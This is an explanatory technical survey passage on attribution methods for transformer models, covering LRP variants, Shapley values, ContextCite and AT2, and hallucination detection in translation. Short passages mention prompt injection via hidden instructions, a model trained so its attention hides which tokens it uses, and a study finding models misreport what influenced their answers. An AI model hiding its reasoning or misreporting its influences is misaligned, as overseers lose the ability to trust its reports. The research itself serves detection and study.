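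Their results for BERT matter more. They masked one token at a time, measured the change in the logit, and correlated the changes with each method's scores:

| Method | Short reviews | Long reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.00 |
| Attention rollout | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| LRP with constant attention weights | 0.52 | 0.26 |

This result is surprising because masking a token also changes the attention weights, and AttnLRP was designed to account for this change. The softmax rule may be too inaccurate to help, since it relies on the slope at a single point. You et al. found that turning the rule off helped most in the middle and later layers. But when they removed many tokens in order of relevance, AttnLRP did slightly better on short reviews and slightly worse on long ones, so neither method is clearly better for BERT.

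### LRP as a modified gradient

Both versions of LRP seem to require special rules for every layer, but Arras and colleagues proved that gradient times input can compute them exactly if we first modify a few operations. The modified model produces the same outputs but has different gradients. For a product, AttnLRP's equal split comes from writing

$$\hat{z} = \tfrac{1}{2}\, ab + \big[\tfrac{1}{2}\, ab\big]_{\text{const}}$$

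where the brackets tell the software to treat their contents as a constant. The value is still *ab*, but the gradient with respect to each factor is halved, so gradient times input gives each factor half the relevance. An activation function *g* becomes

$$\hat{z} = z \cdot \left[\frac{g(z)}{z}\right]_{\text{const}}$$

which passes the relevance on unchanged. The linear layers need no modification at all, and AttnLRP's softmax rule turns out to be ordinary gradient times input. The methods therefore differ only in a few operations:

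| Operation | Gradient times input | Ali and colleagues | AttnLRP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight times value | Full amount to each | All to the value | Half to each |
| Softmax | Ordinary gradient | No relevance | Ordinary gradient |
| Standard deviation | Ordinary gradient | Constant | Constant |
| Activation function | Ordinary gradient | Ordinary gradient, later passed on unchanged | Passed on unchanged |

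Ali and colleagues had already used this trick for their two rules. It is simpler than writing out every rule, and the linear layers no longer need an ε, because gradient times input involves no division there. Arras and colleagues found it 1.8 to 2.0 times as fast as Achtibat and colleagues' software for BERT, and about 1.5 to 1.6 times as fast for a Llama model with 1 billion parameters. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) instead applies LRP rules directly to the graph of operations that the software records for computing gradients.

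The result also shows that LRP scores are the gradient times input of a partly frozen copy of the model, so their accuracy depends on whether the frozen parts mattered to the prediction. We can get a contrastive attribution by starting the backward pass from the difference between two logits, as Arras and colleagues did in their tests.

### Combining gradients with rollout

Chefer, Gur and Wolf used gradients to make attention rollout depend on the chosen output and to give some heads more weight than others. Their first method, in "Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization", multiplies the relevance of each attention weight by its gradient before averaging the heads. A follow-up paper in 2021 dropped the relevance and used the attention weights themselves:

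$$\bar{A} = \frac{1}{H} \sum_h \big( \nabla A_h \odot A_h \big)^{+}$$

Here $A_h$ holds the attention weights of head *h*, $\nabla A_h$ is the gradient of the chosen output with respect to them, ⊙ multiplies entry by entry, and the plus sign sets negative results to zero. The method then adds the identity matrix to each layer's $\bar{A}$ and multiplies the matrices across layers, as in rollout. If a head attends strongly to a separator but the output doesn't depend on that weight, the separator now gets almost no credit. Because the gradient depends on the chosen output, the map for "sie" can also differ from the map for "er".

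In Ali and colleagues' test, the 2021 method scored 0.821 on short reviews and 0.872 on long ones. It did much better than plain rollout but worse than gradient times input, even though the latter doesn't conserve relevance. Achtibat and colleagues criticise the 2021 method for discarding negative evidence. They also point out that the first method's product of gradient and relevance is closer to a squared relevance, so its scores are not shares of the output.

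Later papers extend the idea. *Better Explain Transformers by Illuminating Important Information* (2024) first identifies the important heads, then restricts the relevance to them. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) proposes Grad-ELLM, a method for decoder-only models. In each layer, it multiplies the value vector at a position by a token weight and by the gradient of the next token's logit with respect to the attention output. It then sets negative totals to zero and combines the layers. Using the value vectors improves on attention weights alone, but Grad-ELLM doesn't trace the upper layers back to the input. It can therefore credit "tangled" for information that originally came from "bat".

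### Relevance for position

Word order can matter as much as the words themselves, but Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025) argue in *Revisiting LRP* that AttnLRP and earlier versions of LRP ignore it. In models that add a position code to each token's embedding, part of the relevance belongs to that code, and a method that scores only the embedding loses that part. Ali and colleagues avoided this loss by scoring the sum of the embedding and the code, though that doesn't show how much each one mattered.

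Llama models encode position by rotating each query and key by an angle that depends on its position. Bakish and colleagues extend AttnLRP by assigning half the relevance of each rotated query and key to the rotation. They add the positive part of this relevance from every layer to the token's score.

They restored and removed tokens in order of relevance, much as Ali and colleagues did. For Llama 3 8B, the restoration score rose from 0.365 to 0.377 on multiple-choice questions, but only from 0.559 to 0.562 for next-token prediction on Wikipedia text. Position scores alone reached 0.374 and 0.557, about as good as AttnLRP.

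Bakish and colleagues take this as evidence that position carries much of the signal. But the relevance of a rotated key also depends on the word at that position, so an important word can get a high "position" score wherever it appears. The improvement may also come from how the method combines layers. On film reviews with Llama 2, the full method scored 0.796 and AttnLRP 0.779. Bakish and colleagues' method scored 0.759 without the step that keeps each layer's positive parts.

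### Layer-wise Target Propagation

Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, designed a backward method (LTP) for current decoder-only models. It starts with the output matrix's vector for the token to explain and carries this vector back through the layers, using activations stored from the original run. At the bottom, each input position has its own "effective target", $t_i$, and the token's score is its dot product with the embedding:

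$$R_i = x_i \cdot t_i$$

In each attention head, LTP gives a weight of 0.5 to the path through the values and 0.25 each to the paths through the queries and keys. Llama's feed-forward networks multiply two versions of their input, one of which acts as a gate, and LTP gives each version a weight of 0.5. LTP's softmax rule comes from AttnLRP.

AttnLRP's repeated halving gives the same proportions. LTP also treats the normalisation as constant and replaces the gate's activation function with a line through the origin. Judging by the formulas, the two methods should give the same token scores for Llama models at these default settings. Jantsch and colleagues didn't include AttnLRP in their comparison, so their results are probably best read as further evidence for its rules.

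The LTP experiments used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with factual statements to complete, questions about a passage, and film reviews. One test replaced the highest-ranked tokens with zero vectors, which should lower the probability of the correct answer. The other kept only those tokens, which should preserve that probability. The table shows the second result minus the first, averaged over different numbers of tokens, so higher is better.

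| Method | Facts | Questions about a passage | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 8.6 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Attention rollout | 2.5 | 28.9 | 7.1 |
| Attention from the last token, averaged | 19.2 | 72.4 | 11.5 |
| Gradient | 10.8 | −3.3 | 0.1 |
| Gradient times input | 8.7 | 29.2 | 1.7 |
| Integrated gradients | 14.6 | 61.6 | 11.1 |
| LTP | 28.1 | 74.8 | 30.2 |

LTP performed best on all three datasets. Its lead was large for film reviews, where the evidence is spread over many words, but small for questions about a passage, where averaging the attention weights did nearly as well. Rollout did worse than random order on facts and worse than averaged attention on all three datasets, which fits its known bias towards the first tokens in decoders. Integrated gradients did much better than plain gradients, although Achtibat and colleagues had called it unsuccessful for large transformers.

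LTP didn't win every comparison. It lost to averaged attention on film reviews with Llama 2 (26.3 to 31.9) and to DePass, a forward decomposition method, on facts with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model (15.8 to 20.5).

Jantsch and colleagues also varied the weights, which directly tests whether to treat attention as constant. In a separate run on film reviews with Llama 3.1, the default setting scored 38.3. Sending all the relevance in the attention heads through the values, as Ali and colleagues do, lowered the score to 28.4. So including the queries and keys helped here, whereas in BERT leaving them out brought the scores closer to the effects of masking. The best rule may depend on the model. In Arras and colleagues' grammar tests, the methods also ranked differently for different model families.

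LTP's scores don't add up closely to the logit. Jantsch and colleagues measured a normalised gap of 0.73 on 200 factual statements, which they attribute to the softmax rule. The gap for gradient times input was 1.01. LTP's scores are therefore more useful for ranking tokens than for measuring each token's share of the logit.

LTP is fast because a single backward pass scores everything. For the questions about a passage, it took 129 seconds on Llama 3.1, compared with 5,452 seconds for DePass and 5,371 for activation patching, which changes one part at a time and reruns the model.

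## Removing tokens and measuring the effect

Unlike relevance propagation, ablation requires no rules for how relevance passes through the model's layers. But researchers still have to choose what replaces a removed token and which tokens to remove together, and both choices can change the result.

### Removing one token at a time

The simplest form of ablation, leave-one-out, removes each token in turn and measures the change in the output. If *m* is the margin of "sie" over "er", the score of token *i* is

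$$R_i = m(x) - m(x_{\setminus i})$$

where $x_{\setminus i}$ is the input without that token. A text of 500 tokens takes 501 runs of the model.

Deleting a token shortens the text and shifts the position of every later token. Masking keeps the position but hides its content, either with a marker for unknown words or by blocking attention to it in every layer (Value Zeroing intervenes in one layer at a time). Deletion and masking can both produce inputs unlike anything in training. Replacing the token with a plausible word keeps the text natural, but the score then depends on which word we choose. If we replace "bat" with "mouse", whose German translation "Maus" is also feminine, the model should still output "sie", but if we replace it with "dog" ("Hund", masculine), the model should switch to "er".

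Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, avoid this choice by averaging over every token in the vocabulary. They weight each replacement *w* by how probable the model considers it in that position, given the words on both sides:

$$A_i = \log \frac{P(r \mid p)}{\sum_w P(w \mid p_{\setminus i})\, P(r \mid p_{i \to w})}$$

Here *r* is the response, *p* is the prompt, and $p_{i \to w}$ is the prompt with *w* at position *i*. Suppose the only plausible words are "bat", "mouse" and "dog", with weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, and that they lead to "sie" with probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1. The weighted average is 0.5, so "bat" gets a score of log(0.9/0.5), or about 0.59. A negative score would mean that the original word makes the response less probable than the average replacement does.

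Computing the full sum for one token of the prompt would take about 37,000 runs with the original transformer's vocabulary of about 37,000 tokens. Shilpika and colleagues tested it on eight small models and seven short prompts. One prompt asked what "it" refers to in "The water bottle didn't fit into the bag because it was too big." The labels "Sentence" and "Question", which marked the two parts of the prompt, received high scores in most models, probably because the score covers the whole response, including its format, and not just the choice between "bottle" and "bag".

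### Two cues for the same answer

Leave-one-out fails when the source contains the same evidence twice. In the earlier example of the bat in the attic, each mention scores zero, but deleting both lowers the margin from 4 to 0. *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations* (Ethayarajh and Jurafsky, 2021) uses a similar case to argue for the Shapley value, a way of dividing a payoff among players who earned it together.

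Here the players are tokens, and the payoff *v*(*S*) is the output when only the tokens in the set *S* are present. Imagine adding the tokens one at a time in a random order. A token's Shapley value is the average amount by which the payoff rises when that token joins:

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!} \sum_{R} \big[\, v(S_{R,i} \cup \{i\}) - v(S_{R,i}) \,\big]$$

The sum runs over all *n*! orders of the *n* tokens, and $S_{R,i}$ is the set of tokens that come before *i* in order *R*.

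Two mentions of "bat" can be added in two orders. The first mention added raises the margin from 0 to 4, and the second adds nothing. Each mention therefore adds 4 in one order and 0 in the other, so its Shapley value is the average, 2.

In the baseball example, the model needs both "bat" and "flew" to produce "sie". The word added first now contributes nothing and the one added last contributes 4, so the average for each word is again 2.

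| Case | Leave-one-out | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| Either mention of "bat" is enough | 0 and 0 | 2 and 2 |
| Both "bat" and "flew" are needed | 4 and 4 | 2 and 2 |

Unlike the leave-one-out scores, the Shapley values add up to the actual margin in both cases. But they are also the same in both cases, so they can't show whether deleting one word would change the translation.

Shapley values have other useful properties. A token that never changes the payoff gets zero, and two tokens with the same effect in every combination get the same score. When two payoffs are added, each token's value is the sum of its values for the separate payoffs, which makes contrastive attribution possible. The main drawback is that an exact calculation needs the payoff for every possible set of tokens, and there are more than a million sets for only 20 tokens. Researchers usually average over a random sample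 of token orders instead, but Ethayarajh and Jurafsky warn that these estimates can be imprecise.

### Attention flow as a Shapley value

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky proved that attention flow, which takes much less computation, is a Shapley value for a game whose players are positions in the same layer, such as the input tokens. We calculate one maximum flow through the whole attention graph, and a set of tokens has a payoff equal to the part of that flow that passes through them. We don't recalculate the flow when we remove a token, so removing it always lowers the payoff by exactly that token's flow. The Shapley value is an average of these reductions, so it also equals the token's flow.

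The payoff in this game is flow in the attention graph, not the model's output. If 0.3 units of flow pass through "bat", the theorem guarantees that 0.3 is its fair share of the flow, but removing "bat" might still not change the translation. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky acknowledge that total flow doesn't reflect whether a prediction is correct. They think it reflects the model's confidence, but that is doubtful because the attention graph doesn't include the logits.

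The theorem is also weaker than it sounds, since any list of numbers is a list of Shapley values for the game in which a group's payoff is the sum of its members' numbers. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky argue that raw attention, rollout and leave-one-out scores can't be Shapley values except in degenerate cases. But their proof for raw attention assumes that a removed token's share of attention passes to the other tokens, while for flow they keep the original solution after removing a token. Leave-one-out scores do equal Shapley values whenever the tokens' effects are additive, as they are in the flow game.

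Metzger and colleagues found a problem in the proof. Suppose two tokens can each send 0.5 units to a node that can pass on only 0.5 in total. A maximum flow could take everything from the first token, everything from the second, or any mixture. The tokens are interchangeable, so their Shapley values should be equal, but a single maximum flow doesn't ensure this. Recalculating the flow for every set would give each token 0.25, by the same reasoning as for the two bats. Metzger and colleagues instead calculate a separate flow for each token and define the payoff as the sum of these flows. Each token then gets 0.5, which is a Shapley value by definition, and they call the correspondence trivial.

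Azarkhalili and Libbrecht object that maximum flows, unlike Shapley values, are not unique. When they reversed the direction of all the connections, which should make no difference, the token scores changed for every sentence they tried. Their penalty term removes the ambiguity, but the scores still measure each token's contribution to flow.

Their masking test included KernelShap, which estimates Shapley values for the model's actual output from a sample of ablations. Masking tokens according to KernelShap's rankings lowered the probability of the predicted label by 0.372 on average across the five datasets, compared with 0.364 for plain attention flow. Flow weighted by gradients lowered it by 0.438, even though its scores are Shapley values only for its own flow game. So whether a score is a Shapley value, and for which game, seems to be a poor guide to how well it ranks tokens.

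### ContextCite: many removals and a regression

Removing many parts of the input at once and separating their effects by regression is cheaper than calculating exact Shapley values. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, developed such a method for models that answer from a long context, such as an article. It usually scores whole sentences:

1. Split the context into sentences and have the model respond to a question about it.
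2. Draw random subsets of the sentences, giving each sentence an even chance of staying, and delete the rest.
3. For each subset, calculate the probability *p* that the model would produce its original response.
4. Convert each probability to log-odds and fit a linear model to the results:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} \approx b + \sum_j w_j v_j$$

Here $v_j$ is 1 if sentence *j* is present and 0 if not, and the weight $w_j$ is the sentence's score. Log-odds suit a linear model better than probabilities because they are unbounded. To explain a single statement in the response, ContextCite uses the probability of that statement given the text before it in the response.

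In one example, about the weather in Antarctica, the context had 98 sentences, but ContextCite used only 32 subsets of them. Ordinary regression can't determine 98 weights from 32 measurements, so ContextCite uses LASSO, a form of regression that penalises large weights and sets many weights to zero. This works if only a few sentences matter, which was usually true of the summaries and answers that Cohen-Wang and colleagues examined. In the Antarctica example, two sentences were mainly responsible for the response, and the effect of removing both was about equal to the sum of their separate effects.

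The effects of the two mentions of "bat" don't add up. If "sie" and "er" are the only possible outputs, the margin equals the log-odds of "sie". It is 0 with neither mention present and 4 with one or both. The best linear fit has a constant of 1 and a weight of 2 for each mention (the LASSO penalty would lower the weights slightly). Some of ContextCite's random subsets contain neither mention, so it finds the redundant evidence that leave-one-out misses. But the fitted model's prediction is off by 1 for every subset. It predicts a margin of 1 with neither mention, 3 with either one alone and 5 with both.

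Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on summaries and answers to questions, using Llama-3-8B and the smaller Phi-3-mini. They measured how much the probability of the response fell when they removed the highest-scoring sentences, and how well the scores predicted the effects of new random removals. With only 32 subsets, ContextCite matched or outperformed leave-one-out, gradients, averaged attention and similarity in meaning. Averaged attention came close to ContextCite for Llama but did poorly for Phi.

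ContextCite identifies sentences that influenced a response, whether or not they support it. If a model misreads a sentence and makes a false statement, a search for supporting evidence may find nothing, but ContextCite should find the misread sentence. It also helps detect prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions to the model in a web page or document. When such an attack changed the response, the hidden instruction had the highest score more than 95% of the time.

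### AT2: predicting the effect from attention

ContextCite has to run the model at least 32 more times for every new text. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, avoid this by learning, once for each model, which attention heads predict the effects of removal. Their method, AT2, gives a token or sentence *s* the score

$$w_s = \sum_h \theta_h\, A_h(s)$$

where $A_h(s)$ is the attention that head *h* gives to *s*, averaged over the tokens of the statement to explain. The coefficient $\theta_h$ is the same for every text.

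Suppose one head gives 0.6 of its attention to "bat" and 0.1 to "attic", while another gives 0.1 to "bat" and 0.7 to "attic". If both heads have a coefficient of 1, "attic" scores higher, at 0.8 to 0.7. If AT2 has learned coefficients of 1 for the first head and 0.1 for the second, "bat" scores higher, at 0.61 to 0.17.

To learn the coefficients, AT2 removes random sets of tokens from 2,000 example texts, 32 times per text, by blocking attention to those tokens. It starts from equal coefficients and adjusts them until the total score of the remaining tokens correlates as closely as possible with the log-odds of the original statement. This takes about 64,000 runs of the model. Afterwards, scoring a new text takes less than half the time of a single run. After about 2,000 texts, AT2 has used less computation in total, including training, than ContextCite would at 32 runs per text.

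AT2 consistently outperformed averaged attention and gradients for Llama-3.1-8B, Phi-3.5-mini, and a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model whose answers can also depend on its own intermediate reasoning. It performed about as well as a ContextCite-style regression with a substantial number of runs, even for Phi, where averaged attention again did poorly. AT2's coefficients worked almost as well when learned from general instructions instead of the task being tested. On a test that required combining facts from two passages, keeping only the passages AT2 ranked highest improved the model's answers more than selecting passages with 32 ablations per text did.

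These results show that attention weights contain usable evidence about which tokens matter, but averaging the heads can hide it. For a question about a football player's shortest field goal, one head in Phi attended to the distances of all three of the player's goals, while others attended to seemingly unrelated words. In Phi, the useful heads were mostly in the middle layers, but in the other two models they were spread more evenly across layers, so there is no obvious rule for choosing them without ablations.

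This is compatible with the earlier criticism of attention. AT2 only needs certain heads to attend to the important tokens on ordinary texts, even if those heads don't cause the prediction. An adversary could still train a model so that its attention hides which tokens it uses, as Pruthi and colleagues did, and coefficients learned before that training would probably be misleading afterward.

### Learning from human judgements instead

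*Learning to Explain* (Mihaila, 2026) also trains a method to turn attention into token scores, but uses human judgements instead of ablations. The method, ExpNet, uses only the 12 attention heads in BERT's last layer. For each token, it takes the attention that the token gives to and receives from BERT's special classification position in each head. A small neural network turns these 24 numbers into the probability that a person would mark the word as a reason for the label.

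Mihaila trained ExpNet on two of three tasks at a time (hate speech, film reviews and ungrammatical sentences) and tested it on the third. Depending on the task, ExpNet's F1 score for agreement with human markings was between 0.398 and 0.473, while the best of thirteen other methods scored between 0.350 and 0.396. A language model had produced the training markings for two of the tasks, but people marked all the test sentences.

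ExpNet's scores measure plausibility, whereas AT2's predict the effect of removing tokens. Mihaila prefers agreement with human judgments as a standard, partly because removing tokens can create unnatural text. ExpNet learned only from sentences that BERT classified correctly, but BERT may have classified some of them using tokens that people wouldn't mark.

### Checking what models say they relied on

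Users of closed models usually can't see attention weights or probabilities. In *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026) trained a separate network on prompts and responses alone. Users can also ask a model what it relied on. In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) used ablation to check whether such answers are true.

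In one experiment, researchers gave models short factual questions and a piece of outside information, such as a user's suggested answer, and told them to end with a line naming what they had relied on. The researchers then removed the suggestion and sampled four more answers. They classified a suggestion as influential if the model had adopted it but repeated that answer at most once in the four new samples. They classified it as non-influential if the model had originally given a different answer, or if it gave the suggested answer in at least three of the new samples. They excluded the cases in between.

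Eleven leading models did badly, with balanced accuracy between 0.50 (chance) and 0.66. Balanced accuracy averages the success rates on influential and non-influential suggestions. Nine of them disclosed only 1% to 31% of influential suggestions. GPT-5 mini disclosed 71%, but it also credited 65% of the suggestions that had made no difference.

Zhou and colleagues then trained four open models on their own responses, changing only the final line to match the result of the removal test. The table gives the error rates for user suggestions before and after training:

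| Model | Influential suggestions omitted | Non-influential suggestions credited | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 100% → 14% | 1% → 14% | 0.49 → 0.86 |
| Qwen3-14B | 19% → 6% | 21% → 14% | 0.80 → 0.90 |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 66% → 7% | 14% → 20% | 0.60 → 0.87 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B | 56% → 19% | 19% → 12% | 0.62 → 0.85 |

Before training, Qwen3-8B's rate of false credit was only 1% because it almost always stated that it had relied on nothing. Overall accuracy after training is also weak evidence of improvement, because a simple rule that credits the suggestion whenever the answer agrees with it scores between 0.76 and 0.89. The rule scores this high mainly because models rarely give a suggested wrong answer on their own. Answers that agree with the suggestion are a better test, since the rule does no better than chance on them. On these answers, training raised balanced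 accuracy from 0.49 to 0.77 for Qwen3-8B, from 0.68 to 0.82 for Qwen3-14B and from 0.64 to 0.74 for DeepSeek-R1-7B.

Training Qwen3-8B to acknowledge suggestions in its reasoning brought its balanced accuracy to 0.74 in the reasoning but left it at 0.50 in the final answer, which is the part users see. Training only on user suggestions also lowered its accuracy at reporting the influence of search tools from 0.72 to 0.53. Adding tools, retrieved passages and another AI's answers to the training raised that figure to 0.84, but hardly helped with notes in the system prompt, the standing instructions an operator gives a model.

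Zhou and colleagues don't claim that the trained models can observe their own workings. A model might predict much of its dependence on suggestions just by learning to guess which questions it would get right without help.

The removal test also misses redundant evidence, as leave-one-out does. If a user and a retrieved passage suggest the same wrong answer, removing either one leaves the other in place. The test could then label both as having no influence and count "none" as the correct statement, even if the model would have answered differently with both removed. The experiments with two pieces of information avoided this problem because the pieces always supported different answers.

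## How much comes from the source and how much from the text already generated

A translation can be fluent but almost unrelated to its source, because a model can often predict the next word from the target prefix (the words already generated) alone. To measure how much a model depends on the source and how much on the prefix, researchers need to know what fraction of a prediction comes from the source, but most attribution scores aren't expressed as fractions of a total.

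Dividing a prediction into shares requires nonnegative scores that add up to a fixed quantity, such as the logit. If two inputs score 3 and −1, the total is 2, but it makes little sense to say that the first input supplied 150% of it. Ablation scores can add up to more than the whole margin, as they did for "bat" and "flew". Gradients have no fixed total either, and dividing each one by their sum would give shares of the model's sensitivity, not of its prediction.

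### Dividing the relevance

Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2020), in *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation*, chose relevance propagation because its scores should add up to the logit. To keep the scores from going negative, they used a rule that rewards only the inputs that raise a neuron's value. Leaving out biases, it is

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{(z_i w_{ij})^+}{\sum_k (z_k w_{kj})^+}\, R_j$$

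where the plus sign sets negative numbers to zero. In the earlier example, inputs that contributed 6 and −2 to a neuron with a relevance of 2 received scores of 3 and −1. Under this rule they receive 2 and 0. Voita and colleagues also tried giving positive and negative evidence equal weight, but rejected this because the heat maps didn't look reasonable. That is a test of plausibility, so it doesn't tell us which rule is more faithful.

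The relevance starts at the model's highest logit and moves down through the decoder. At each layer, some of it crosses to the encoder's output, and the rest continues towards the prefix. The part that crossed then moves down through the encoder to the source tokens. With the total set to 1, the shares for output token *t* satisfy

$$R_t(\text{source}) + R_t(\text{prefix}) = 1$$

The first output token has no prefix, so its source share is 1 by definition.

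The models were English–French transformers trained on random subsets of 1 million to 30 million sentence pairs. The results are averages over 1,000 evaluation pairs with the same source length and the same target length, for example 20 source tokens and 23 target tokens, so that positions are comparable across pairs.

### What raises and lowers the source's share

The source's share fell as the translation grew, most sharply at the end-of-sentence token. Voita and colleagues suggest that a longer prefix leaves less doubt about which source words to use, and that fluency requires more attention to what came before. Part of the decline could come simply from the growing number of prefix tokens. If all tokens contributed equally, 20 source tokens would supply 95% of a prediction with one prefix token and 48% with 22.

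They also found that source contributions spread over more tokens until about two-thirds of the translation was complete, then became more concentrated. The final punctuation mark and the end-of-sentence token were exceptions and drew on much of the source, presumably because whether to stop depends on whether the whole source has been translated.

Next, they replaced the prefix with the beginning of an unrelated French sentence. The source's share dropped at every position, even when the unrelated prefix was only one token. The share was higher when the prefix was the model's own translation than when it was a human translation. Machine translations tend to use simpler wording and follow the source's word order more closely, which may make the relevant source words easier to find.

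The drop with unrelated prefixes bears on a theory about hallucination, which in translation means output detached from the source. In ordinary training, a model always receives a correct prefix, but in use it receives its own output, mistakes included. This mismatch is known as exposure bias, and researchers suspected that it teaches models to trust the prefix too much. Minimum risk training avoids the mismatch by having the model produce several candidate translations $\tilde{y}$ of each source *x* and minimising their expected error:

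$$\sum_{\tilde{y}} P(\tilde{y} \mid x)\, \Delta(\tilde{y}, y)$$

Δ measures how far a candidate is from the correct translation *y*. Given unrelated prefixes, the model trained this way had the highest source share and the most concentrated source contributions of all the models compared.

A simpler remedy, replacing 10% of the target tokens with random ones during training, also raised the source's share. Doing the same to the source tokens lowered that share when the prefix was unrelated. These results fit the theory, but the two from random replacement are weaker evidence, because a model should learn to rely less on whichever input contains random words, whether or not exposure bias is the problem.

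Models trained on more data generally had higher source shares and more concentrated contributions. During training, the source's share first fell, then rose, and finally declined slightly as the model settled. The model trained on 1 million pairs was close to its final pattern after about 20,000 batches. The early fall and rise may occur because a model first learns which French words tend to follow each other and only then learns to translate, but the shares alone aren't enough to confirm this.

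### Shares that add up only after rescaling

Arras and colleagues left this version of relevance propagation out of their benchmark. They point out that it doesn't conserve relevance inside the attention layers, and that its scores add up to a fixed total only because a later step rescales them.

Suppose the logit is 10, the source tokens end up with a relevance of 3 and the prefix tokens with 1, and the other 6 is lost. Rescaling gives the source a share of 75% and the prefix 25%. If all the lost relevance belonged to the prefix, the correct shares would be 30% for the source and 70% for the prefix.

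The exact percentages are therefore doubtful. Comparisons between models or positions are safer, though they assume the losses are similar in each case. A different method has also reproduced some of the patterns, including the growing influence of the prefix and the decline in the source's share at the end of a translation.

### ALTI+, from the source words to the output

That method is ALTI, which Ferrando and colleagues extended to encoder-decoder models as ALTI+. They wanted to explain individual predictions, whereas the earlier study had reported only averages over a dataset. ALTI+ works in four steps:

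1. In the encoder, it multiplies ALTI's layer matrices to find how much of each output vector comes from each source token.
2. In each decoder layer, it splits the output of the cross-attention block into one part for each encoder vector and one for the residual connection, which carries what the decoder has computed so far. ALTI's distance measure turns these parts into shares that add up to 1.
3. It divides the residual connection's share among the prefix positions, according to their shares in the layer's self-attention.
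4. It combines the decoder layers from the bottom up.

For the source tokens, the last step is

$$R^{l} = C^{l}_{\text{dec}}\, R^{l-1} + C^{l}_{\text{cross}}\, C_{\text{enc}}$$

where $C_{\text{enc}}$ comes from the first step, $C^{l}_{\text{cross}}$ holds the encoder's shares from the second and $C^{l}_{\text{dec}}$ holds the prefix positions' shares from the third. The last term covers what layer *l* takes directly from the encoder. The other term covers source information that lower layers had already collected.

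Suppose every position in the first decoder layer takes half its vector from the encoder and half from the prefix, and in the second layer the current position takes 0.4 from the encoder and 0.6 from the first layer's vectors. The source's share is then 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7, which leaves 0.3 for the prefix. If the 0.4 comes entirely from the encoder vector at "tangled", and 30% of that vector comes from "bat", then "bat" contributes 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12 of the current position's vector by this route.

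ALTI+ has the same limitations as ALTI, so its shares are the same for "sie" and "er". It discards negative values and rescales the rest in every layer, so the objection to rescaling applies to it too, and its shares are best understood as shares of the support for the decoder's final vector.

In a six-layer German–English model, Ferrando and colleagues found that 41% of an encoder output vector came from the token at the same position, on average. The figure was above 47% in a larger model that translates between 100 languages, although its encoder has twice as many layers. Brunner and colleagues had earlier estimated only about 10% for an encoder-only model. Even in the multilingual model, more than half of an average encoder vector came from other positions.

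In the word-alignment test, the cross-attention shares from the fifth layer had an error rate of 38.8%, compared with 47.7% for attention weights. They also did better than vector lengths but worse than the later logit terms in ALTI-Logit. The test covers only the second step of ALTI+, so it doesn't measure whether the full trace from source to output is accurate.

The multilingual model's source shares were much lower when it translated from English into Zulu or Xhosa than in the opposite direction. Ferrando and colleagues suspect that the model handles a prefix in a less familiar language somewhat like a corrupted one and uses the source less. Another possible reason is that Zulu and Xhosa have long words, which tokenizers often split into many pieces, and the later pieces depend heavily on the earlier ones.

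### Attention to the end-of-sentence token

ALTI+ also made it possible to check Ferrando and Costa-jussà's argument that attending to the end of the source lets a model rely on the prefix. In the ALTI+ maps, the end-of-sentence token contributed almost nothing despite receiving large attention weights.

Ferrando and colleagues also found that when a token whose vector has almost no length received more attention, the residual connection usually contributed more. The correlation was high in almost every layer, which they take as proof of the argument. But the contributions are shares that must add up to 1, so the residual connection's share has to rise when attention moves to such a token. The correlation confirms what this attention does to the layer's output, but it doesn't show why the model learned to do it.

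Voita and colleagues, however, found that the end-of-sentence token contributed more to the translation than any other source token. They suggest that it helps the model track the distance to the end of the sentence. The difference could also come from the methods, which would make the two results compatible. ALTI+ treats the attention weights as fixed, but the relevance rules pass some credit through the calculation of those weights. A token that draws attention away from other words could then receive a lot of relevance without supplying any content.

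### Detecting hallucinated translations

Ferrando and colleagues tested ALTI+ on hallucinations they induced by inserting an unknown-word marker into the prefix. They selected sentences whose translations scored at least 20 BLEU without the marker and no more than 3 with it. The source's share dropped in these cases, but a model given a corrupted prefix may not behave like one that hallucinates on its own.

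In *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucinations in Machine Translation*, Dale, Voita and colleagues (2022) therefore used natural errors. Their data came from 1.8 million German–English translations by one model. Other researchers had picked out 3,415 suspicious ones, and professional annotators found 323 hallucinations among them. For each translation, Dale and colleagues averaged the source's ALTI+ share over all output tokens and treated a low average as a sign of possible hallucination.

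The table compares this with the model's own average log-probability for the translation and with LaBSE, a separate network that compares the meaning of the source and the translation. AUC is the percentage chance that a detector ranks a random hallucination as more suspicious than a random non-hallucinated translation. Precision is the percentage of flagged translations that are hallucinations when the detector catches 90% of all hallucinations.

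| Detector | All hallucinations: AUC | Precision | Fully detached: AUC | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability | 83.0 | 13.9 | 93.5 | 31.0 |
| Source share (ALTI+) | 84.9 | 12.5 | 98.7 | 67.4 |
| LaBSE | 91.7 | 25.9 | 98.5 | 70.3 |

Source share is very good at detecting translations with no connection to the source, and it needs only the translation model. For hallucinations in general, it is no better than log-probability, probably mainly because it is averaged over the whole translation. If 18 words of a translation have a source share of 0.7 and two invented words have a share of 0.2, the average is still 0.65. The precision figures come from translations that already looked suspicious, so precision could be much lower in everyday use, where hallucinations are rarer.

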